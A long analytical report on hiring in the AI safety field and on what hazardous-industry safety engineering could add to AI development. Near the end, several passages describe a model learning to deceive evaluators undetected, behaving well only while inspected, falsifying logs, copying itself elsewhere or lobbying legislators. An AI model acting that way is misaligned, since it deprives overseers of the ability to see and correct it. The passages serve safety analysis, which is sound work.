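| 80,000 Hours | Survey of 38 leaders, 2025 | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience | Institutional |
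| | | Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know about AI | None of the three |
| MATS Research | 23 interviews, late 2025 | Senior research supervisors | Mostly research experience, some institutional |
| | | Engineers who can work on large production codebases | Production |
| | | Governance candidates who have worked in government | Institutional |
| 80,000 Hours | Conversation with Ryan Kidd, January 2026 | Research managers, executives, founders | Mostly institutional |
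| Topaz and colleagues | Hiring experience, talks with about 30 leaders, 2026 | Programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff | Institutional |
| BlueDot | More than 10 hiring managers | Engineers who can lead projects | Production |
| | | Policy leads | Institutional |
| | | Research and communications leads | Mostly none of the three |
| Zurek | Review of published sources, April 2026 | Heads of operations, grantmakers | Institutional |
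| Zurek | 3,654 job postings, 2023–26 | Security and software engineers at AI companies | Production |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A founder needs to manage an organisation well, but also needs an idea and a willingness to take risks. A grantmaker needs some institutional experience, but also has to judge whether a research proposal makes sense. Reclassifying these roles wouldn't put any of them under hazardous-industry experience.

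### Does anybody ask for hazardous-industry experience?

The job board data can't settle this, because 80,000 Hours has no tag for safety engineering. A hazard analyst job might appear under "research" or "other" (4.8% of postings). The interview studies are slightly better evidence, because interviewees could have complained that they couldn't find anyone to do a hazard analysis. No such complaint appears in the published summaries.

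OpenAI asks for this experience directly in its advertisement for a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, who would write hazard analyses and safety cases for its robots. The work includes failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. OpenAI prefers candidates who know standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, and it mentions aerospace, medical devices and industrial equipment as relevant backgrounds. The salary is $381,000 to $423,000, plus shares.

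So OpenAI knows that the profession exists and is willing to pay for it. But the job concerns machines that can physically injure someone, and these already have established standards and regulators. The job doesn't show that OpenAI would hire a safety engineer to analyse an AI agent that works only with software.

The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to that. In early 2026 it advertised for people to work out how AI agents might escape human control and what could prevent it. The advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, lists experience with risk analyses or safety cases from AI safety, cybersecurity, national security "or another domain". A nuclear safety engineer would meet that criterion. It also lists deep familiarity with either cybersecurity or the AI safety literature, which most nuclear safety engineers don't have. However, the institute presents these criteria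 as examples and doesn't expect one applicant to meet them all.

In an earlier advertisement, the same institute (AISI) sought a machine-learning research scientist to develop safety cases for AI, and noted that safety cases are already standard in other industries. The job title suggests that the institute wanted to borrow the method and have machine-learning researchers adapt it. This may be the right choice if the hard part is finding out what a model will do, but someone who had spent twenty years writing safety cases would have to compete on machine-learning skills.

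Frontier companies advertise for experts on dangerous materials. In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, including analysts of nuclear and radiological harm, explosives, scams and cybercrime, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). In March it had advertised a job paying $245,000 to $285,000 for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026).

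These jobs require knowledge of hazards, which differs from experience of controlling them. An analyst has to recognise when an innocent-looking question about a chemical is a step towards a weapon, and to think like someone trying to avoid detection. A safety manager at a chemical plant has to prevent accidents, such as a reaction overheating. One chemist might know how to do both, but Anthropic is hiring for the analyst's skills.

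Employers don't always require a safety background. OpenAI says applicants for its *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* job need no earlier experience in safety or alignment. It does want them to understand research on frontier models, so the job is easier to enter from ordinary AI research than from aviation safety.

### When AI does more of the research

Employers expect AI to increase the value of experience. Teichman heard that some teams at frontier companies had completely changed how they worked within three years, and that teams were starting to let AI agents build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and somebody had to rewrite it later.

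For this reason, the organisations he spoke to expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They expected more demand for people who choose good research questions, exercise judgement, deal well with other people and can direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, though hardly any had wanted to hire one in early 2024.

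This would favour both production and institutional experience. Checking an agent's code is similar to what senior engineers already do for junior colleagues. 80,000 Hours expects more demand for mid-career managers who can review AI output, train staff to use AI tools and coordinate teams of humans and AIs. Topaz and colleagues add that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would leave relatively more for generalists to do. Demand for security staff is harder to predict. Zurek thinks it depends on how cybersecurity work changes now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos are very good at hacking.

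Kairos has become more optimistic about training junior people. It used to think its best trainees would take one to three years to have an impact, which it worried might be too slow. It now estimates five to nine months, and is expanding its support for university groups. Kairos and the employers who think junior people are not worth hiring could both be right if a few exceptional young people advance very quickly while ordinary junior jobs disappear. But senior engineers start as junior ones, so employers who stop hiring beginners will eventually have fewer experienced people to choose from, unless AI has taken over senior engineers' work too.

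These forecasts don't have much of a track record. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs. When a reader of the later study asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked, but that the report's predictions seemed directionally right.

### How much can employers' answers prove?

Employers have direct experience of trying to fill roles such as head of operations, so their answers are good evidence of what is delaying the work they already plan to do. Several kinds of employer report trouble finding managers, so the problem is probably real.

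The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the same people contributed to several of them. Ryan Kidd managed and edited the first MATS study, guided the second and was the main source for the January article by 80,000 Hours. Zurek wrote both the review and the analysis of job postings. She had been in the field for four months when the review came out, and she warns that much of it depends on what Kidd and MATS have published. Several of the publishers also train or advise people who want these jobs, and BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own course.

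Whether an employer reports a shortage also depends on what it offers and requires. BlueDot's hiring managers worked at small organisations that can't match the salaries of large technology companies. If such an organisation wants an experienced engineer who already worries about AI risk and will take a large pay cut, it will have trouble finding one even if experienced engineers are plentiful.

Existing employers may also be the wrong people to ask about work that nobody is doing yet. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The company already has one, but the economy may still need more companies. Similarly, an organisation that has never done a hazard analysis has no vacancy for a hazard analyst, so it can't report trouble filling one. The lack of a vacancy doesn't show whether the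 organisation would benefit from hiring one.

Employers may not notice that they lack a skill until something goes wrong. METR, for example, hired a security lead after its security incidents. A month before the incidents, it might not have named security as the skill it most lacked.

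## Why do experienced professionals struggle to get hired?

AI safety organisations say they can't find enough experienced managers, and some leave jobs open for months, even though they receive hundreds of applications for a single job. Experienced applicants mostly blame the hiring process, which relies on personal connections and on signals that outsiders don't know how to send. They have a good case, but so many people apply that even a faultless process would reject most qualified applicants.

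80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill. Yet one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. People have reported spending 30 seconds or five minutes reading an application, so reading all 670 would take under six hours at the faster speed and about 56 hours at the slower one.

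Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* how a field could be short of people when every vacancy draws hundreds of applicants with top credentials. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered that applicants with good credentials often don't fit the role, which may need a particular mix of skills and a lot of knowledge of the field. He added that organisations may lack the management capacity to take on more staff, though this reason is a little circular when the missing staff are managers. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that technology companies in a hurry during the pandemic had hired imperfect candidates and trained them.

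### The two interview studies

The most detailed accounts of what happens to applicants are two interview studies that the same two people posted on the EA Forum in 2026. One had run operations at consultancies, the other had led technology teams, and both were trying to enter AI safety themselves. They acknowledge that this makes them more likely to see a barrier.

The first study approached about 20 organisations and obtained seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Most respondents worked at organisations that do governance work or bring newcomers into the field, so the study offers little evidence about technical research groups.

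The second study added 25 interviews: 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. Most of the 18 came through the first article, which had described the barriers, so people with a bad experience are probably overrepresented. The write-up also doesn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking.

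The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, in technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications, operations and education. None of those fields is a hazardous industry, except perhaps healthcare, so the two studies are mainly evidence about institutional experience. Nobody seems to have interviewed refinery or aviation engineers about applying for AI safety jobs.

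### Who hears about the job

Nearly everyone in the first study said or implied that they usually hired through personal connections. For example, a departing employee recommends a successor, or a manager remembers someone from a conference. In the field-building blog post *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) guesses that 30 to 50% of paid roles don't go through an open hiring round. Some of these roles go to volunteers who proved useful, or to people who did a small contract first.

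Other industries also hire through referrals. A reader quoted a guide for job seekers that says about 70% of all jobs are filled this way. If that figure were reliable, AI safety would be relatively open. Whom the insiders know matters more, and people who joined AI safety from university mostly know other young people in the field.

Employers have practical reasons to prefer referrals. Open rounds take a lot of staff time, and generative AI has made written applications easy to produce and hard to trust. Ben West, who wants to hire generalists, described the difficulty of advertising for them in a reply to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). He thinks talented young people won't apply if he puts "senior" in the job title. If he asks for people who can do a certain task, he mostly learns who is confident, and if he asks for people who have already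 done it, he excludes those who could learn. Acquaintances who know his standards can judge candidates for him, but then he doesn't hire from outside his circle.

Marais, a freelance web designer, spent about six months trying to get into that circle. She redesigned one organisation's events page and another's whole website without pay, took courses, went to conferences and treated her paid work as a side project. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract. She worries that organisations can exploit people who care about the cause and have to work unpaid to get a paid job. Unpaid work also favours applicants with savings or a partner's income.

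### What the interviewer looks for

Applicants who get an interview may find that their experience means little to the interviewer. Three organisations in the second study had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. One applicant with about 15 years in senior digital product roles found that organisations couldn't think of a use for those skills. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told her that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She replied that public health workers constantly have to act on new problems with too little information. Health departments had to do this in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 was new.

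Some interviewers look for familiarity with the community instead. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were supposedly about values but really tested which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had done, or whether they knew the right vocabulary. According to gergo, the useful background, which he calls "context", includes knowing what each organisation does and how it expects to reduce risk. It also includes familiarity with longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now), books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and the effects of FTX's collapse. He describes a highly skilled professional whom Open Philanthropy rejected in the first round for a chief of staff job. The candidate said they understood why only after attending an effective altruism conference.

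Parts of this list are relevant to some jobs. For example, a fundraiser should know why FTX's collapse still matters to the field's donors. But a newcomer can care a great deal about AI risk without knowing how insiders talk about it.

Interviewers may have little experience of the work themselves. In eight accounts, experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning how to assess the job. Some were early in their careers or relied heavily on AI-generated questions. An interviewer who has never run a finance department will find it hard to tell a good answer about cash flow from one that merely sounds good, so she may understandably fall back on questions about AI risk, where she can judge the answers.

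Age probably plays a part too. For senior posts, gergo expects hiring managers to choose a less experienced insider over an older professional who might argue with them about which risks matter most. He thinks older people are harder to persuade on average, but admits this may not be true of a particular applicant. If he is right about the managers, they are rejecting people for a trait they haven't checked for. A willingness to argue can also be useful in a chief operating officer, and is part of the reason to hire an experienced one.

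These problems affect some experienced people more than others. According to gergo, context matters less in information security, experimental research, marketing and operations, and more in strategy, fundraising and management. Production engineers should therefore find it easier to get into the field than former executives.

### Eight stages in eight months

One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included several interviews with leaders, a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of tests and then met a final interviewer who wasn't familiar with the earlier work.

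The total time spent on hiring is easy to underestimate because applicants spend most of it. If 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four of those hours lead to a job. Even if 90% of the applications are worthless AI text, the other 50 people still spend 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

Employers accept long procedures because they fear a bad hire, and some say they would rather leave a post empty. One reader who had worked in regulated finance said that firms there accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about vacancies. Which attitude makes sense depends on how long each search takes, how often it produces a bad hire, and how much damage a bad hire does. Suppose an organisation plans over two years. A fast search takes two months and produces a bad hire 30% of the time, while a slow one takes eight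 months and does so 10% of the time. A bad hire leaves after six months, and a second search of the same kind finds someone good. On these invented figures, the fast search gives about five more months of good work on average, before counting any damage. The slow search is better only if a bad hire does more damage than 25 months of good work can make up for.

A bad office manager is unlikely to do much damage, but a bad grantmaker might, and so might a bad hire who handles confidential results from an AI company. An organisation that uses the same eight-stage hiring process for all three roles is probably too cautious about the office manager. Funders add to the caution. According to gergo, a dismissal can count against an organisation when it next asks for money.

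### Can a newcomer learn the field in weeks?

Those in the first study who thought weeks were enough to learn the background for most generalist roles said that professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. In their best example, an organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned the necessary background in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A reader who runs programmes at a think tank covering dozens of subjects agreed, and estimated that it takes two or three weeks.

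Other readers didn't believe it. One suspected that people who make this claim have low standards, and thought newcomers would need far more individual mentoring than they get. One of the people behind the Generator Residency said that a programme manager in a small organisation makes highly strategic decisions almost every week, and that people without a good understanding of AI safety tend to get them wrong. In his experience, reaching the necessary level of understanding can take months, and many newcomers never do.

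These two sides may have different jobs in mind. Suppose a programme manager has to arrange a course on AI risk for government officials. She can hire an expert to write the material and manage the budget, staff and deadlines herself, without knowing much about the subject. Now suppose she also has to decide whether the money would do more good paying for the course or for four research fellows. A manager from outside the field might choose the option that reaches more people, because her last employer measured success that way. A year might pass before anyone noticed that the course had taught the wrong officials.

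Hiring insiders also causes problems. One interviewee described operations staff with no operations background who made decisions the way researchers would, and others had to correct their work. Another had seen researchers become managers out of duty and learn to manage people from courses and AI tools. A third worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to track down former staff to reconstruct them. An experienced administrator would probably have kept records from the first month.

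No one has tested either claim properly. In a small test, researchers could give outsiders three weeks of reading and conversation, then ask them and some insiders to make the same ten programme decisions. Experienced people would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the outsiders did about as well as the insiders, organisations would have little reason to demand years in the community.

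### Commitment is a separate requirement

Employers also want staff who care about the mission. The field calls this "alignment", which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems. It is easy to confuse with context. A reader of Marais's post explained the difference using their own job in communications. They understood their employer's product and knew everyone involved, but had a low opinion of the product and would leave for a better offer. An interviewer who tests commitment by asking about vocabulary might accept that person and reject a newcomer who cares about the mission but doesn't know the terms.

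One argument for requiring strong commitment to the mission is that employees gain standing and contacts that they keep after leaving and may later use against the employer's aims. This is a serious worry with a researcher who might go on to make AI more capable, but it seems remote with a head of human resources. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* cites the success of outside hires at effective altruism organisations as a reason to doubt that operations staff need to share the mission, though it allows that sharing it may matter more at new organisations. Some employers in the first study also thought that low pay and an uncertain career already put off most people who don't care about the mission.

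### Hard and soft operations

Topaz and colleagues divide operations work into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations are the finance, law and human resources posts that outsiders can usually fill. They think soft operations, which include managing programmes and developing talent, require commitment to the mission and enough knowledge of the field to recognise a good opportunity.

The distinction is harder to apply to an actual vacancy. 80,000 Hours advertised for a chief of staff for its operations team, which had 15 staff in four sub-teams and planned to grow to more than 20 in 2026. The team handles human resources, recruiting, finance, governance, legal matters, the office, events, and technology and security. Most of this is hard operations, but the chief of staff would help lead the team and advise its director, which sounds soft. The job also falls on both sides of gergo's division, because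 it is in both operations and management.

The decisions in an operations job are easier to classify than the job itself, because some need operational experience and others need knowledge of the field. Someone who has run the back office of a hospital will have dealt with payroll that stops working as the team grows, or a weak manager in one of the four sub-teams. But if the events staff have time for only one of two conferences, one for doctoral students and one for legislators, somebody has to know which the field needs more. At 80,000 Hours, the chief of staff could leave that choice to colleagues who run programmes. In an organisation of five people there may be nobody else to ask, and more than half of the technical organisations in McAleese's count had five people or fewer.

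So a large organisation has less excuse for insisting on insiders. The person from the Generator Residency partly agreed, saying that bigger organisations can make soft jobs specialised enough for people with less context. For operations posts, the interviewee in the first study who had done the most hiring looked for experience at any kind of nonprofit, because it teaches people about legal obligations and funding cycles. A charity's finance director would meet that requirement, which is much less demanding than requiring years in AI safety.

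### Reasons not to blame the employers for everything

Some applicants were weaker than their CVs suggested. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and thinking independently. Other recruiters received CVs that matched the advertisement suspiciously well, and some candidates couldn't talk about the experience they had listed.

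Work tests are imperfect evidence too. One applicant reported a test that focused on a different skill from the one the job description emphasised. But outsiders and insiders at least do the same task, and employers in the first study came closer to agreeing on work tests than on any other method for operations jobs.

Competition accounts for many rejections. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to go further. If only those 20 could do the job and there was one opening, a manager who chose perfectly would still reject 19 of them. A reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* observed that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants can hire the very best and still turn away many similarly capable people. Each of them might reasonably suspect bias, and a rejection letter without feedback doesn't correct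 that impression.

The figure of 20 is also hard to reconcile with the much smaller numbers of suitable applicants that Topaz and colleagues report. The organisations may have been filling different jobs, or one manager may have counted people who could learn the field while the others counted only those who already knew it. If the second explanation is right, part of the shortage comes from requiring applicants to know the field already.

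Not every employer has a shortage. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring generalists wasn't one of its main problems, because a referral had solved its latest hiring problem. A well-connected group that needs one operations manager every three years can rely on referrals indefinitely, but a group trying to double in size will soon run out of people it knows.

There may also be fewer vacancies than talk of a talent shortage suggests. A researcher who co-wrote the interview studies searched four job boards from mid-August to mid-September 2025 and found 25 generalist jobs in AI safety that matched his skills. That is about 20 a month for everyone with a similar background, and many will have attracted hundreds of applicants.

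### Will growth solve the problem?

Some interviewees expect the problem to go away without intervention, because more senior people will apply as the field becomes better known, and growing organisations will need specialists whom nobody on their staff knows. Public discussion of AI risk is already reaching professionals outside the community, and job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies have left some of them looking for new work. Some experienced professionals have already moved into the field. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* was written by someone who spent ten years as a school principal in Abu Dhabi and later moved into a full-time AI safety role over about a year.

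Others think the pattern reinforces itself, because each group of recruits helps to choose the next. Growth alone wouldn't change the mix, because a field that grows by referral can add more of the same kind of people. Meanwhile, outsiders run out of money or patience. For seven of the professionals in the second study, continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Five had turned to their own projects, such as consultancies, and three more were considering it. Those projects may be useful, but they don't fill roles such as chief operating officer at existing organisations.

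*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* finds almost no entry routes designed for mid-career professionals and suggests that programmes seek out promising people instead of waiting for applications. This would help with referrals, since outsiders would have someone to vouch for them, but it wouldn't help much if interviewers still judged them by which conferences they had attended.

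The self-reinforcing view seems more plausible for small organisations, and the self-correcting view for those large enough to have a proper recruitment team. Better data could settle the matter. If the problem is correcting itself, the share of senior hires who knew nobody at the organisation beforehand should rise each year, and senior vacancies should fill faster. If it is reinforcing itself, that share will stay flat while total staff numbers grow. It would also help to know what happens to the 19 qualified people rejected in each round. If most of them find another AI safety job within a year, the job market is slow but works. If most return to their old professions, the field is losing people that employers say they need. Employers could get the hiring figures from their own recruitment records, and could find out what happened to the runners-up by emailing them a year later.

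## What do safety engineers say the field is missing, and would it transfer?

Safety engineers who have looked at AI say its developers set no limit on the risk they will accept, test models without analysing the systems around them, and give no independent person the power to stop a project. They are describing a lack of hazardous-industry experience, which AI safety employers almost never advertise for. Some of their practices would transfer well, especially to AI agents with a defined job, but their methods for calculating failure rates would not, because they need long records or a good model of how the system works.

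### How a refinery decides that a risk is too high

The former ExxonMobil engineer who writes for MIRI starts with the risk matrix, a grid that many industries use to compare hundreds of dangers. One side shows how likely an event is in a year, usually to the nearest factor of ten. The other shows how bad it would be, from an injury that needs first aid up to a death. A valve that scalds a worker might be a 1 in 10 event, and a gas leak that poisons an operator a 1 in 10,000 event. (The engineer made these probabilities up, since real ones take a long time to work out.)

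An event's place on the grid determines what the company does about it. Most competently run American oil companies would tolerate a risk in the orange zone only while they schedule repairs, and would watch it closely. They might shut down the whole plant over a risk in the red zone that they can't reduce even temporarily. If an accident could poison a nearby city, assessors extend the grid and demand several layers of protection, and a company that can't show the required level of safety doesn't start. That is the principle, but the engineer admits in a footnote that companies try everything, including motivated reasoning, before they shut a plant.

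Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on safety in many industries, distrusts the standard risk matrix. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she argues that nobody can accurately predict how likely an accident is in a new design, because past records describe older designs. Her example is an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, whose official assessment rated the loss of flight information on the displays as catastrophic but improbable. The assessors had counted duplicate hardware and rigorous software development as protection. Duplicates help when a part wears out, but software doesn't wear out, and most accidents involving software come from incomplete requirements. Leveson's own analysis found realistic scenarios for every failure the assessors had rated improbable.

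### Putting AI on the matrix

The MIRI post places AI on the matrix anyway. The engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible scenario and bases its likelihood on a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. The table compares the 5% figure with three limits from the post.

| Limit | Probability | What it covers | How many times larger 5% is |
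|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single risk that a refinery routinely accepts | About 1 in 10,000 | One death in one year | 500 |
| NASA's limit for crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 | Death of the crew on one mission | 14 |
| Arthur Compton's limit for the atomic bomb | 3 in 1,000,000 | Death of everyone on Earth | 17,000 |

The refinery figure is close to an American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, it also matches the upper limit that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed for nuclear power. Starr wanted designers to aim much lower, at 1 in 100 million.

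Only Compton's limit concerns the same consequence as the AI estimate. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Before anyone had calculated the chance of this, Compton decided he would leave the project if it was above three in a million. The AI estimate of 5% is about 17,000 times that limit.

The comparison is loose because the refinery limit covers one year and one source of danger, whereas the 5% is a total for the whole field of AI. If the 5% were spread evenly over 50 years and five companies, each company would impose a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. That is only twice the refinery limit, though it is the risk of everyone dying rather than one worker. It is still about 67 times Compton's limit. But Compton's limit wasn't yearly either, so it is fairer to compare the 5% total with his figure than with the refinery's.

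A bigger problem is that the 5%, like Carlsmith's estimate, is a matter of judgement. NASA can compare its limit with actual launches, and the failure rate of crewed launches is nearer 1%, which is worse than the limit. Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate an answer. Nobody can check the survey figure in either way, and Leveson's criticism of likelihood estimates applies fully to it. Even if the experts' median were 100 times too high, the true risk would still be about 170 times Compton's limit. But someone who thinks extinction from AI is no more credible than a meteor hitting the refinery has no reason to make this comparison.

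Another difference is that astronauts know the danger and choose to fly, while most people have had no say in whether companies build advanced AI. But the comparison ignores AI's benefits, as the engineer acknowledges.

Despite these objections, several heads of leading AI companies have stated or implied a chance of catastrophe far above three in a million, and they continue to build. Whatever the true number is, they are accepting a much higher risk than Compton said he would have accepted.

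The engineer also estimates the residual risk, guessing very roughly that an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, that leaves a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, still at least 17 times Compton's limit. When the post appeared in December 2025, the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. Such an estimate would be unreliable, but outsiders could at least challenge it.

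### Failures that nobody notices

Reliability engineers distinguish between evident failures, which show up in normal operation, and hidden failures, which show up only when somebody needs the broken part. A tyre that goes flat on the road is an evident failure, while a flat spare is a hidden one. In a refinery, a fuel valve that has stuck open may cause no trouble until a furnace malfunctions and the operator has to cut off the fuel.

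An example with invented numbers shows why hidden failures matter. Suppose the furnace malfunctions once in ten years and the valve is stuck 1% of the time. The two then coincide about once in 1,000 years. If nobody checks the valve and it is stuck half the time, they coincide about once in 20 years, even though the plant looks the same on an ordinary day.

The MIRI post applies this distinction to AI training. Developers sometimes test a model in a simulated situation where it could gain something by deceiving them. If it does deceive them, the failure is evident, and they might then train the model to pass the test. But the training rewards any change that gets a pass, so it can make the model either honest or better at deceiving without getting caught. The second outcome turns an evident failure into a hidden one, which the engineer finds "pretty darn terrifying".

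AI safety researchers already know about this problem, and some of them call training against such tests the "Most Forbidden Technique". Someone from a refinery could add a routine of listing every protection that matters only in an emergency and deciding who tests each one and how often. This might catch faults like the one in METR's web application, whose login had silently stopped working. The routine would work less well on the model itself, because a deceptive model, unlike a stuck valve, might recognise the inspection and behave well until it was over.

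### When every part works

Leveson's best-known principle, from her book *Engineering a Safer World*, is that safety is "a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). This means testing each part separately can't show that the whole is safe.

A 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how this can happen. Leveson (2026) traces the accident through the plant's controls in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. A protective device then closed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly,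 so they added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

The protective devices had worked as their designers intended. The operators' mistake was reasonable, because everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene and the catalyst couldn't react. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests, even though similar incidents had occurred at other Shell installations.

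An AI company could make the same mistake if it changed a model's training data but still relied on a safety test of the earlier version. It could also test a model thoroughly on its own, then connect it to a payment account and a second agent that can approve payments. Each part might work as intended, but together they could send money without any person's approval. Finding such combinations is a large part of hazard analysts' work, and they can start before anyone fully understands the model.

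Someone who modelled AI risks for the UK government's AI institute in 2024 has applied Leveson's approach to losing control of AI, in an essay named after her book, *Engineering a Safer World*. The essay covers what each person or organisation that is supposed to keep AI safe can observe, whether they understand it, how they decide, and what they can do. For example, a company observes its agents mainly through logs, so an agent could hide its actions by falsifying the logs. A regulator might receive accurate information but have too few staff to analyse it.

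The essay also points out that a capable AI agent, unlike a reactor in a chemical plant, might alter its own records, copy itself to another site or lobby a legislator. The controls therefore have to withstand an opponent as well as accidents, so part of the work is security engineering. A refinery engineer would be good at mapping the controls but would probably need help from someone who knows how attackers get around them.

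### Independent challenge and the authority to stop

Independent challenge means that someone who didn't design a system tries to show that it is unsafe. Designers usually start out wanting to show that it is safe. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the official report found that the safety work had concentrated on showing the aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might be unsafe. Leveson thinks this is typical when the safety work comes late. By then a major change could end the project, so people are under strong pressure not to find problems that would require one.

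A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines, and who takes existential risk from AI seriously, made a similar case to effective altruists in 2026. The engineer wanted independent people to challenge designers' work, instead of designers certifying it themselves, and wanted those who make safety-critical decisions to be legally accountable. The engineer also said that before an AI company releases a model, it should be able to say who can halt the release, what evidence they need, and what happens to dissent when launching would make money. The engineer argued that nobody would accept a new kind of reactor just because its builders had tested it extensively and published a responsible scaling policy.

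These demands are the easiest part of the engineers' case to transfer, because they don't depend on how a model works. A company could decide today who can halt a release, but it has to give that person real authority. During a test of an American missile in its underground silo, a safety engineer warned against continuing because there was too much oxygen in the silo. The test went on, and a fire destroyed the missile, according to an Air Force account quoted in Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). The engineer's experience didn't prevent the fire because he could only advise. An AI company might gain as little from hiring safety engineers if they too can only advise.

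### Khlaaf's objection to the word "safety"

Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety-critical software for nuclear plants, accuses AI companies of using her profession's vocabulary without its methods. She and Sarah Myers West, her colleague at the AI Now Institute, call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. *The AI Safety Circus*, a June 2026 podcast episode from Computer Says Kill featuring Khlaaf, describes the result as a shrunken version of an established field.

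Khlaaf and Myers West give the term "safety case" as one example. Traditionally the limit on risk comes first, and engineers then write the safety case to show that a system meets it. The two say that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead treats the safety case as one of the protective measures and derives a target from it, so the system isn't judged against a limit set in advance.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security it means staging a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which doesn't test anyone's response. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general benchmarks as evidence of safety, because the same system can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather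 than vehicles in general.

Their most important complaint is that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much of it to accept. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept. This objection is hard to answer, and it would still apply if AI companies hired many former nuclear engineers. Meeting it would also take institutional experience, because someone has to organise the public decision Starr had in mind.

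Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they dismiss worries about autonomous AI as speculative and too hard to verify to belong in a safety framework. Their paper is mainly about military uses, where a system has a definite purpose and standards already exist. But an untested hazard can still be real, and hazard analysis exists partly to find dangers before the first accident. The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to leave an agent's own actions out of the analysis. Khlaaf and the former ExxonMobil engineer agree that AI companies lack rigour, but the engineer wants to halt frontier development because of a danger Khlaaf regards as a distraction. A company that recruits safety engineers could therefore hire people with either view.

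### Which industry should AI copy?

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that AI is simply the newest technology to need a safety regime. It suggests borrowing from aircraft certification, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, and the US government's cybersecurity framework.

Aircraft certification may be a poor model, though. Leveson explains that commercial aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by investigating accidents and correcting the designs. This works when designs change slowly enough that lessons from one aircraft still apply to the next. When airlines introduced computerised controls and displays, accident rates on those aircraft went up, and pilots began to make different kinds of mistake. Frontier AI companies replace their models far more often than aircraft makers replace their designs.

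A commenter on the LessWrong post *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies* predicts that most lessons from aviation and medicine will fail to transfer. The commenter argues that checklists suit well-understood work, which AI research mostly isn't. If a company imports an expensive practice that doesn't fit, staff learn to follow it only for show. They then get used to breaking safety rules without consequence, which safety specialists call the normalisation of deviance. The commenter makes an exception for a culture in which people can report mistakes without fear.

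System safety, Leveson's branch of the profession, has a history closer to AI's. American engineers created it in the 1950s for intercontinental ballistic missiles, as MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* recounts. The missiles were new and complicated, the government wanted them quickly, and engineers could do little testing. Four of 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In one case, the designers of the silo's lift had planned for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but hadn't considered that a crew might need to lower it with the fuel still on board. The lift failed in the last five feet of the descent.

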